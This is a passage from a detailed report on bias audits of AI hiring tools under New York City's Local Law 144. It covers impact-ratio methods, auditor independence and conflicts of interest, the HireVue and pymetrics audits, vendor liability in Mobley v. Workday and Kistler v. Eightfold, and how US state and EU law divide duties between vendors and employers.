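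Filippi and colleagues worked at Holistic AI, which sells these audits. They propose two measures that cover the whole range of scores, the average ratio across all cut-offs and the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For candidates of two or more ethnicities under Model 3, these are 0.83 and 65%. They accept that if an employer has a fixed cut-off, the auditor should use it. For a single employer, the ratio at that cut-off is the better measure. A vendor whose customers use different cut-offs could publish the ratio for the top half, quarter and tenth of scorers, so that each customer could use the one closest to its own cut-off.

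### Ratios above one and tools that "passed"

The city defines an impact ratio as a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, so it can't exceed 1.0. Yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected had at least one ratio above 1.0. Most of these were DCI's audits of HireVue tools, where the method of combining results sometimes meant that groups were compared with one that did not have the highest rate. Another audit appeared to choose its comparison group only from groups that made up more than 2% of the data.

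The choice of comparison group can change which side of 0.8 a result falls on. Suppose three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 42%. The lowest group's ratio is 0.70 when compared with the highest group but 0.84 when compared with the middle group. In the second case, the only sign of trouble is the highest group's ratio of 1.2. *Auditing Work* reports that one auditor saw a different weakness in the city's own method. Disparate-impact analyses have traditionally chosen the groups to compare before looking at the data, but New York's formula picks the comparison group from the results, which this auditor thought undermined the statistics.

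Readers of a summary often lack the information to notice such problems. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of first use, which the law requires employers to disclose, in 86% of the audits. They could not identify the job in 62% or the auditor in 3.4%. For two tools that flag suspected plagiarism and analyse images of test-takers, being selected was bad for the applicant, so a reader who interpreted the ratios in the usual way would get them backwards.

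All the ratios below 0.8 came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The others had no clear pattern. Missing data, small groups and pooling make it hard to tell how much of this reflects the tools.

Some companies drew much firmer conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, based entirely on test data, came with a dashboard that marked every result green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when the race or sex of most applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool, though clients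 may not have published any failed audits.

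## Can an auditor paid by the audited firm be independent?

A New York employer chooses and pays its own bias auditor, and can hire a different one the next year if it dislikes the result. A vendor that commissions an audit for its customers has the same power. An auditor that reports low ratios may therefore lose business to one that finds records with higher ratios. The city requires auditors to be independent, but it does not treat the fee as a conflict of interest.

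### The city's definition of independence

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" but does not define independence. The definition is in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An auditor must be "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope, and is not independent if it:

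- has taken part in using, developing or distributing the tool, now or in the past;
- has an employment relationship, at any point during the audit, with the vendor or with an employer that uses or wants to use the tool; or
- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in any of these companies at any point during the audit.

The bans on employment and financial interests apply only during the audit. An accountant who left the vendor last week and never worked on the tool could start auditing it today.

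The rules do not define "financial interest." In financial auditing, a direct financial interest usually means a holding such as shares. If the phrase means the same in New York's rules, an auditor that gets 90% of its income from one vendor can still audit that vendor's tool.

The rules don't mention advice, so it is also unclear whether an auditor may sell it. Suppose an auditor finds an impact ratio of 0.7, charges the vendor for advice on which inputs to drop, and returns a year later to audit the revised tool. If the advice counts as developing the tool, the auditor can never audit it again, and if not, the auditor will be checking whether its own advice worked. Auditors and their clients choose which reading to follow.

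Auditors need no licence, qualification or membership of a professional body. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper that uses the New York law as its case study, notes that the rules also let auditors decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A client can therefore shop around for an undemanding auditor, and a candidate who reads the audit summary would probably not notice that it had done so.

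### Auditors who also advise

The interviewees in *Auditing Work* disagreed about what an auditor should do. They sold four kinds of service, and some sold more than one. Some prepared companies for an audit, for instance by helping them collect and organise data. Some conducted the audit and wrote the report. Others advised clients on reducing bias, and two certified that an audit had followed proper procedure. Both certifiers also conducted audits, but the study does not report whether they certified their own.

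Two interviewees who prepared companies for audits refused to call themselves auditors. They thought an auditor should assess a system once and give no advice. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a policy report for the Ada Lovelace Institute based on the same research, adds that the interviewees who offered this preparation did not go on to conduct the audit. But one interviewee who conducted audits saw no conflict in also selling advice, and another gave clients legal advice along with the audit.

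Many interviewees had audited companies they already worked with. An earlier relationship may help an auditor get data, but it also gives the auditor more to lose from an unwelcome report. Two interviewees thought the fee alone might threaten independence.

*Auditing Work* reports that some employers had another department conduct the audit, on the grounds that it was independent of the department using the tool. The final rules exclude this because the department's staff work for the employer. The city made that explicit only in its second draft of the rules, in December 2022, which may explain some of the earliest cases. *Auditing Work* does not report how many cases there were.

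Auditors defend close relationships with clients mainly by saying that they produce better audits. One said that clients needed better data practices before a good audit was possible, and that improving those practices meant working closely with them. This is plausible, given how much trouble auditors had getting usable data. Several interviewees also described wider benefits. One said the law had made clients think about responsible AI, and that an audit left a company with a single document describing its system. Another said that such a document helped staff see that they were entitled to a say in how their company used AI.

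These reports come from people who sell the services, and two of them said that wider advisory work paid better than helping with audits. They may be right about the benefits, but a company could get most of those benefits by hiring one firm to organise its data and another to audit the tool. A small employer would then have to pay two firms, though, and the second would need time to learn what the first already knew.

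In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) propose a different separation, in which the company tests its own tool and the auditor checks the evidence against published criteria. They argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the distance to judge their own work, but accept that direct testing may be a better guard against rubber-stamping. They also consider an auditor independent when the client pays, if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. They had a stake in that conclusion because they were affiliated with BABL AI, one of the busiest auditors under the New York law.

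### The HireVue and pymetrics audits

Two vendors bought outside audits in 2020, before New York required any. HireVue, which sells video interviews and assessments, hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). Pymetrics, a HireVue competitor whose game-based tests the Stanford team later studied, hired computer scientists at Northeastern University. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) reports that a third vendor, Humanly, had an outside firm check its chatbot's vocabulary for problematic language. All three vendors called their checks AI audits.

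HireVue had faced criticism over bias in its video interviews, and Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) suggested that public relations may have been part of its motive for the audit. ORCAA examined HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career candidates, which scored recorded interviews and games on eight competencies, such as adaptability. ORCAA and HireVue together chose the case to examine, in which the highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

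ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) calls the process "an extended conversation". ORCAA asked HireVue's staff, a customer, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the company's assessments could fail. It then worked with HireVue to rank their concerns, and drew up lists of fixes. ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

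ORCAA reached this conclusion without analysing HireVue's data independently or testing its models, according to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*. HireVue's chief data scientist replied in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that the company had not limited ORCAA's access, and that ORCAA had chosen to focus on how the algorithm affected people. ORCAA also accepted HireVue's word about which fixes the company had made.

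The audit did lead to at least one change. HireVue had been setting aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little content. The audit prompted an analysis, which showed that this rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates gave very short answers more often. HireVue began scoring those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap. This supports the auditors' case for working closely with clients, although it does not show that the algorithm gave those candidates better scores than a person would have.

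HireVue's publicity claimed more than the audit did. ORCAA had written that the audit was not comprehensive and that the case it examined was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. HireVue's press release (2021) called it "a representative use case". Where ORCAA's conclusion began "The assessments", the release also replaced "The" with the company's name, which made a finding about one type of product sound like one about all of them. The release did mention that the audit concerned early-career hiring, as HireVue pointed out to its critics.

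The pymetrics audit tested a narrower claim in more depth. The company said it checked every model against the four-fifths rule before release and retrained any that failed. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, confirmed from the source code that the software performed this check. The researchers also tried to trick the software into approving a biased model by feeding it doctored training data, as a client might, and failed each time.

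The software did not prevent a pymetrics data scientist from skipping the check. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors thought this offered reasonable protection and concluded that pymetrics had "passed this audit".

The Northeastern team did more to protect its independence than New York now requires. pymetrics paid through a grant to the university, and the team received all the money before it delivered its findings. The team did not tell the company in advance which tests it would run, and it kept the right to publish bad results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. Wilson published the contract and budget in *Algorithm Audits*, along with a promise not to work for a competitor. The team had considered working for free but, as *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021) explains, feared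 setting a precedent that would restrict auditing to people with another source of income.

| | HireVue | pymetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | A consultancy | University researchers |
| Who paid | HireVue | pymetrics, through a grant to the university |
| Main evidence | Documents and interviews | Source code, documents and data |
| What the auditor examined | One use of one type of assessment | How the company builds and checks its models |
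| Auditor's conclusion | The assessments "work as advertised" | pymetrics "passed this audit" |

Brookings finds it relevant that academics with other means of support did the more thorough audit, while a firm that depends on clients did the less thorough one. Funding may partly explain the difference, but two cases can't establish that. The auditors also used different methods, and ORCAA interviewed the people affected. Both vendors chose to be audited, so they probably expected to do reasonably well. O'Neil told The Markup that the most common reason for losing an auditing job was that a company's lawyers feared learning of a problem the company couldn't fix.

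Even the pymetrics audit gave less assurance than its result suggests. Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring* reports that, according to co-founder Frida Polli, pymetrics hired the audit team to ensure its tests "didn't produce a disparate impact on race or gender". But the team agreed beforehand not to question the company's use of the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of race and sex. It also didn't examine the company's yearly checks on models already in use.

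The racial disparities that Bommasani and colleagues later found for some positions screened by pymetrics do not prove the audit wrong, because pymetrics tested each model on past players whose race it knew, while the later study counted the people who applied for each position. For example, a model might recommend 50% of Black players and 55% of white players in the test group, a ratio of 0.91. Among applicants for one job, the rates might be 40% and 55%, a ratio of 0.73. The terms of payment left the Northeastern team free to report whatever it found, but the team had not agreed to examine real applicants.

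### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that client payment can corrupt an audit comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to choose and pay outside auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system in a two-year experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. According to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, 233 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat entered the new system and 240 kept the old one.

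In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever they reported. An independent agency repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, according to 3ie, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

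Because plants entered the new system at random, the comparison is good evidence that the reforms caused the improvement. It can't show which reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Auditors have less reason to lie when the client can't dismiss them and when they expect someone to repeat their measurements. A city that copied the central pool but not the repeat checks might get much less than an 80% improvement.

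Gujarat's fall in pollution may be harder to reproduce under New York's audit law than its fall in false reports. Gujarat's plants had to meet a legal pollution limit, so an honest report could expose a violation, but New York's law sets no limit on disparities.

### Repeating an AI audit

New York could adopt the financial part of the Gujarat system fairly easily. Employers would pay a fee to the city, which would assign each one an auditor from a pool. Employers could no longer choose a cheaper auditor, and some would get one who didn't know their tool, but the audit calculation is simple enough that most competent auditors should be able to do it.

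The repeat checks would be harder to copy in hiring audits. A second auditor given the same file of applicants should get exactly the same ratios, whereas a second pollution reading at a chimney may differ from the first. But recalculating the ratios would catch only arithmetic mistakes, and two honest auditors who choose their own records can reach different results.

| Period | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
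|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 50 of 100 | 38 of 100 | 0.76 |
| July to December | 50 of 100 | 46 of 100 | 0.92 |
| Full year | 100 of 200 | 84 of 200 | 0.84 |

An auditor who used the first six months would report a ratio below four-fifths, while one who used the whole year would not, and neither report would be false. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that auditors can also construct test data in several ways, with very different results. Before the city could penalise an auditor for a mismatch, it would have to specify which period and jobs to include and how to treat applicants whose race is unknown.

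ORCAA's conclusion that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised" would be even harder to check, because a second auditor could interview different people and rank their concerns differently, and no agreed measurement exists to show which auditor was right.

In Gujarat, emission readings just below the limit were a sign of false reporting. Researchers could check the published New York audits for a similarly suspicious cluster of impact ratios just above 0.8. An interviewee with experience at a vendor told Groves that "everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight". Such a cluster would give the city a reason to recheck those audits first, but it would not prove that auditors had adjusted their results, since employers might have fixed their tools or withheld worse audits.

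### How the law restrains financial auditors

Companies also pay for audits of their own accounts, so payment by the client does not by itself make an audit worthless. But US law restricts financial auditors of public companies in ways that New York does not restrict bias auditors. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

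The act bars an auditor from selling certain services to a company whose accounts it audits, including bookkeeping, legal services and the design of financial information systems. Other services, such as tax advice, need approval from the audit committee of the company's board. That committee, whose members must be independent of management, also hires the auditor. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after five years.

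| | Financial audit of a US public company | New York bias audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Independent members of the board | The employer or vendor, in any way it likes |
| Advice from the auditor | The law bans several kinds | The rules do not mention it |
| Length of the relationship | The lead partner changes after five years | No limit |
| Checks on the auditor | Registration and inspections by an oversight board | No registration or routine inspection |

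If New York had similar rules, an auditor could not set up an employer's system for recording hiring data and then audit the results. The interviewee who provided both legal advice and an audit would have to choose one.

Brookings adds that financial auditors can be liable if they knowingly or negligently help a client commit fraud. A bias auditor who cleared a discriminatory tool would share the client's liability only if their contract said so. Investors also want accurate accounts, and an auditor that misses a large fraud can lose investors' trust and other clients. Job applicants have no comparable influence over bias auditors.

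These restraints have not made financial audits reliable in every case. Ernst & Young, which Brookings cites as an example of reputational damage, missed about $2 billion of alleged fraud at the German payments company Wirecard. Brookings also says that the US oversight board has made limited use of its powers, with uncertain effects. Financial auditing has specific rules worth copying, especially on advice, but they may not be enough.

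### Standards and accreditation for AI auditors

Groves recommends separate standards for firms that prepare companies for audits, audit them or certify them, and wants each firm to do only one of these jobs. An oversight body would accredit auditors, check their work and list them on a public register, as a professional institute does for accountants in England and Wales. Employers could then use the register to find a qualified auditor, and the body could remove bad auditors from it.

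In 2023 and 2024, auditors were still assembling their own standards. One interviewee in *Auditing Work* followed ISAE 3000, a general international standard for assurance work other than financial audits, along with draft criteria from another organisation in the study. Lam and colleagues wanted auditors to have standard training and accreditation, but found that courses were only starting to appear.

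In July 2025, an international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, set requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures a company uses to govern its AI. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard that forbids certification bodies to sell consultancy on management systems. That separates auditing from consulting much more clearly than New York's rules do. But a certificate for good procedures is not evidence that a particular hiring tool treats applicants equally, and New York does not require its bias auditors to meet either standard.

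Some auditors have adopted the form of a financial audit. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), on a soft-skills test from the vendor Harver, contains a letter of assurance with sections on the auditor's independence and opinion. The introduction published with it goes further, saying that the findings indicate compliance with the audit requirements, "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased". The phrase "our tools" suggests that Harver wrote it.

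Complying with New York's hiring law does not ensure that a tool is fair, and accrediting the auditor would not prevent a client from advertising a bias audit as proof of fairness. ISO/IEC 17021-1 addresses this problem by requiring certification bodies to prohibit their clients from publishing misleading statements about a certificate. New York could write a similar condition into its rules, so that an auditor would have to object when a client made such a claim.

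## Who is legally answerable when a vendor's tool discriminates?

US employers are legally responsible for discrimination in their own hiring, whoever made the software. A vendor may also be liable, although the leading case against one has not reached trial. There are four ways to hold a vendor or builder responsible: a statute can impose duties on it directly, a court can treat it as the employer's agent, consumer-reporting law can cover its scores, or a contract can require it to repay a customer's losses. Unlike New York's hiring law, the prospect of paying for a biased tool gives a vendor a reason to look for bias.

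### Workday as the employer's agent

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected each time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. His complaint also alleged that Workday's screening drew on pymetrics, whose games the Stanford team studied.

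Workday replied that federal discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, not software vendors. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The federal laws against job discrimination by race, sex, age and disability define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. A company becomes an agent when an employer delegates to it something employers traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants. Lin saw no basis for treating software differently from a person who sorts résumés in an office.

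At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. So unless the vendor were liable as an agent, nobody would be liable on that ground. The employers could still face a disparate-impact claim, which requires no intent, but they would then be answering for something the vendor did deliberately and hid from them.

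Lin also limited who counts as an agent. If an employer sorts workers by birth date in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The builder of a general-purpose model falls between the spreadsheet's maker and Workday. The model takes part in the decision when it picks five résumés out of 50, but its builder may never have agreed to screen anyone. Lin's reasoning depends on what the employer delegated, so a vendor that builds a screening product on the model seems much more likely to be liable than the model's builder.

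The court dismissed two of Mobley's theories. It held that Workday was not an employment agency, because it screened people who had already applied and did not find candidates for employers. It also held that Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate, since knowing about a tool's effects is not the same as intending them. Only the disparate impact theory remained in the federal case.

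At that stage Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. Mobley's string of rejections made them plausible but would be weak proof at a trial. The plaintiffs have since cited testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, if each decision were independent, fewer than one in 2,000 people who applied 100 times would get no offers. If the chance of an offer were 2% each time, 13% would get none, and people with poor chances probably send more applications.

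### The case by late 2026

In May 2025 Lin let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective action by opting in individually. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* records that four more plaintiffs over 40 had joined Mobley, each of whom had submitted hundreds of applications and received almost no interviews. More than 15,000 people have since opted in. New York's bias audit doesn't measure age, so a clean audit wouldn't be evidence against their claim.

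Workday then argued that the federal age law protects only employees, not applicants, from disparate impact. HR Dive reports that Workday relied on decisions by the federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits. Lin ruled for the applicants in March 2026. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought the order changed very little, which is fair as to the lawsuit itself, since the claim continued. But because courts disagree on the question, a higher court could still end the age claim. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the question early to the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

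A ruling of 22 June may matter more to other vendors. Workday argued that California's employment discrimination law did not protect several plaintiffs who lived outside the state and had applied for jobs elsewhere. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman and colleagues, explains that Lin let their claims proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from California. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that Lin also rejected Workday's argument that it couldn't be liable if its customer wasn't, because in California an agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination. New York City could not easily regulate vendors based elsewhere, but many vendors are based in California, and if Lin's reading stands, that state could hold them liable for discrimination against applicants across the country.

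The plaintiffs asked in September for permission to sue on behalf of much larger classes, covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two different companies built the three disputed features, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that no evidence shows the features ever scored most of the 15,000.

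These arguments come from a defendant, but the point about scoring is serious, because a person rejected by an employer that never switched on the features has no claim about them. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, four years after Mobley sued. She has not ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### What a lawsuit can obtain and an auditor can't

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand documents, data and sworn testimony from the other and can subpoena outsiders. This process, called discovery, doesn't depend on licence terms. The table compares what a New York bias auditor can get with what the Mobley plaintiffs have been able to seek.

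| Evidence | New York auditor | Plaintiffs in Mobley |
|---|---|---|
| An employer's applicant records | From the employer, if its contracts allow | By subpoena to the employer |
| Records of the vendor's other customers | Only if the vendor or those customers agree | By subpoena to each customer |
| The vendor's own bias tests | Only if the vendor agrees | No, because they are privileged |
| The make-up of the vendor's own workforce | Only if the vendor agrees | Yes, by court order |
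| Sworn testimony from the vendor's staff | No | Yes |

The entries on privilege and workforce figures come from Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler's May 2026 order. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday could withhold its bias tests because its lawyers had chosen the data, used the results to give legal advice and sent nothing to a regulator. A public fact sheet saying that Workday tests for bias did not waive the privilege. But because Workday uses its own tools to hire, it had to hand over the workforce reports it files with federal agencies. Those reports bear on whether it knew of disparities.

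Lin upheld the order in June, according to *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers. The firm advises clients to keep tests for legal advice separate from tests for compliance, because routine audits under rules like New York's would be much harder to withhold. A vendor can follow that advice by running its most thorough tests under its lawyers' direction and giving its customers' auditors only what New York's table requires. But if the vendor cites good results from privileged tests to defend itself in court, it will probably have to disclose the data behind them.

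Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant records. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) attributes this to the customer contract, which says that the customer owns its data. Workday did not control the records because it could not demand them from its customers. Yet when the plaintiffs subpoenaed customers, some told them to ask Workday instead, and Beeler could only encourage everyone to cooperate.

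The missing records have already weakened the plaintiffs' case. Workday says their expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained does not include it. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Such anecdotes can't measure a difference in rates, but an expert with ages and outcomes from both groups could. If applicants over 40 advanced at 0.8 times the rate of younger ones where the features were off, and at 0.6 times where they were on, the gap would point to the software, unless the two groups of employers differed in some other way. An auditor working for a single employer with the features on would see only the 0.6 ratio.

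Discovery works only if the lawyers use it. In January 2026, Lin noted in the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that the plaintiffs' lawyers had held Workday's customer list since October and had not subpoenaed anyone. A yearly audit is a much weaker check than discovery, but it costs far less and doesn't take four years.

### Kistler v. Eightfold AI and the credit-report theory

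Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik are suing Eightfold AI, another screening vendor, but they do not allege discrimination. They filed in a California state court on 20 January 2026, and Eightfold moved the case to federal court in March, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* brings claims under that act and two California laws, one on investigative reports about consumers and one on unfair competition.

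The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers companies that, for a fee, regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. It applies to background checks for jobs as well as to credit. An employer must tell the applicant that it will get such a report and must obtain their written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must give them a copy. The company that made the report must show people their files on request and investigate anything they dispute.

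The new step in the case is to treat Eightfold's "Match Score" for ranking candidates as one of these reports, according to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold compiled their personal data without telling them or getting their consent. They also allege that Eightfold labels applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before anyone reads their applications, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

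Eightfold asked the court in April to dismiss the case. It argued that the act doesn't cover software that analyses applicants' own submissions for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). As of early December there was no public report of a ruling.

The case may depend on where the data came from. Eightfold resembles a tool the employer runs for itself if it scores only the résumé that an applicant sent to that employer, but it looks much more like a background-check company if it adds information from elsewhere. The plaintiffs' best textual argument is that the act covers "evaluating" information as well as assembling it, so it could cover a score even without outside data. But that reading might also cover a consultant who grades an employer's written tests, which Congress probably did not have in mind.

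If Kistler and Bhaumik win, applicants could use the credit-reporting law to see their files and have errors corrected, which no bias audit lets them do. Someone rejected because the software misread a date on their résumé could find the mistake in the file, but not in an impact ratio. The theory would do less about disparate impact, because a report can be accurate about every applicant and still favour one group.

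### What a contract can shift

A contract can determine whether the vendor or the employer ends up paying for discrimination, but it can't stop an applicant from suing either of them. The usual device is an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. AI Now told the City Council in 2020 that several vendors offered one.

Software contracts often cap the vendor's total liability, commonly at about a year's fees. Suppose an employer pays $60,000 a year for a screening tool and settles a discrimination claim for $365,000, the amount iTutorGroup paid. If the vendor's indemnity is subject to the cap, the vendor pays $60,000 and the employer pays the other $305,000. The vendor then has less reason to fix the tool than the size of the settlement suggests. Some contracts instead make the customer indemnify the vendor for how the customer uses the product. Colorado's new AI act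 voids terms that would indemnify a developer or deployer for its own discrimination.

Contract clauses on data may be more useful to an employer than an indemnity, because the employer needs records for an audit every year and may never be sued. CDF Labor Law advises employers to negotiate for ownership of their applicants' data and scores, the results of any bias tests, and the vendor's help in lawsuits and investigations. Duane Morris also recommends negotiating for audit rights. Workday's contract already gives customers ownership of their content, which should help an auditor get one employer's records, but it doesn't give that employer Workday's tests or results from other customers.

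### How four laws divide the duties

Illinois, California, Colorado and the European Union divide responsibility for hiring tools differently. In the table, "vendor" means the company that supplies the tool. Colorado calls this company a developer, and the EU calls it a provider.

| Law | Vendor | Employer | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | The AI provisions name no duty | Must not use AI with a discriminatory effect; must tell workers and applicants that it uses AI | 1 January 2026 |
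| California civil rights regulations | Liable as an employer when it acts as the employer's agent | Liable for discrimination; must keep records for four years | 1 October 2025 |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Must give deployers documentation | Must give notice, explain adverse decisions and offer human review | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, hiring tools | Must test, document and monitor the tool | Must follow instructions, oversee the tool and inform workers and applicants | 2 December 2027 |

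Illinois, like New York, puts the duties on employers, but it also prohibits discriminatory results. An Illinois employer with an impact ratio of 0.5 therefore has a legal problem as well as a reputational one. Connecticut also focuses on employers. Since October 2026, employers there have been unable to defend a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of an automated tool, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

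California's civil rights regulations, which are separate from its privacy regulations, define an agent as anyone who performs a traditional employer function, such as applicant screening, on the employer's behalf, including through an automated system. This definition is close to Lin's theory. The regulations also make bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case, along with the quality of the tests and what the company did about the results. Vendors can therefore benefit from showing their tests to a court, whereas Beeler's order lets them keep the tests secret. They will presumably disclose good results and claim privilege over bad ones.

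Colorado's 2024 law would have required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature dropped that duty from the replacement act, although Mills says the new act includes it. The new act deals mainly with notices, documentation and review, and leaves discrimination to the state's existing civil rights law, with fault divided between developer and deployer. Colorado employers will be entitled to documents from their vendors, while New York employers have to bargain for them. The documents may still not show how the tool treats different groups.

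### Vendors and builders under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places most obligations on the vendor. It classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Before selling such a tool, the vendor must examine its data for possible bias, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and supply instructions that describe the tool's accuracy and limits. It must also keep monitoring the tool once it is in use. For hiring tools, the vendor checks its own compliance, whereas New York requires an outside auditor.

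An employer in the EU must follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool, and report serious problems to the vendor. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved, and tell employees and their representatives before introducing one at work. An employer can also take on the vendor's duties, including testing and documentation. For example, if it adapts a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, it may become the provider of a high-risk system.

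Under the act, builders of general-purpose models must give documentation to vendors that integrate the models into their products, but need not give it to employers that buy the finished tools. Most open-source models are exempt. The documentation must cover the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture and size, the type and origin of its training data, and how to integrate it. It need not include impact ratios for hiring, so a vendor that receives all the required documentation could still have to find out for itself whether the model favours some applicants' names over others.

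These documentation duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine builders since August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The duties for hiring tools were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May to postpone them to 2 December 2027. European employers therefore can't yet rely on the part of the act that would help them most.

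### The federal retreat from disparate impact

New York's audits measure disparate impact, and the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the law against it. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate impact theory in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The EEOC, which had backed Mobley against Workday a year earlier, deleted its guidance on measuring adverse impact in hiring software. It also closed pending complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. The federal memo of June 2026 went further and questioned the theory's legal basis.

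The federal government has also opposed state rules. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued to block Colorado's 2024 law, and the Justice Department joined on its side. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* describes an argument in the case that requiring AI systems to avoid a differential impact on protected groups compels speech and imposes the state's ideology. A judge suspended enforcement in April at the joint request of xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general, who expected the legislature to replace the law. The legislature did so the next month, so no court ruled on the argument.

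Supporters of the retreat say that liability for unequal outcomes pushes employers to consider race to avoid being sued. For example, when pymetrics retrained a model that had failed the four-fifths rule for a racial group, it changed the model because of its results by race. On this view, the company was treating applicants as members of groups to satisfy a rule of thumb.

Defenders reply that disparate-impact law does not require equal results, since an employer can keep a requirement that is relevant to the job. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required diplomas and test scores for jobs that didn't need them, which excluded far more Black applicants than white ones. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, so a presidential order can't repeal it. The AARP, which represents older Americans, has supported the theory in the Workday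 case, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

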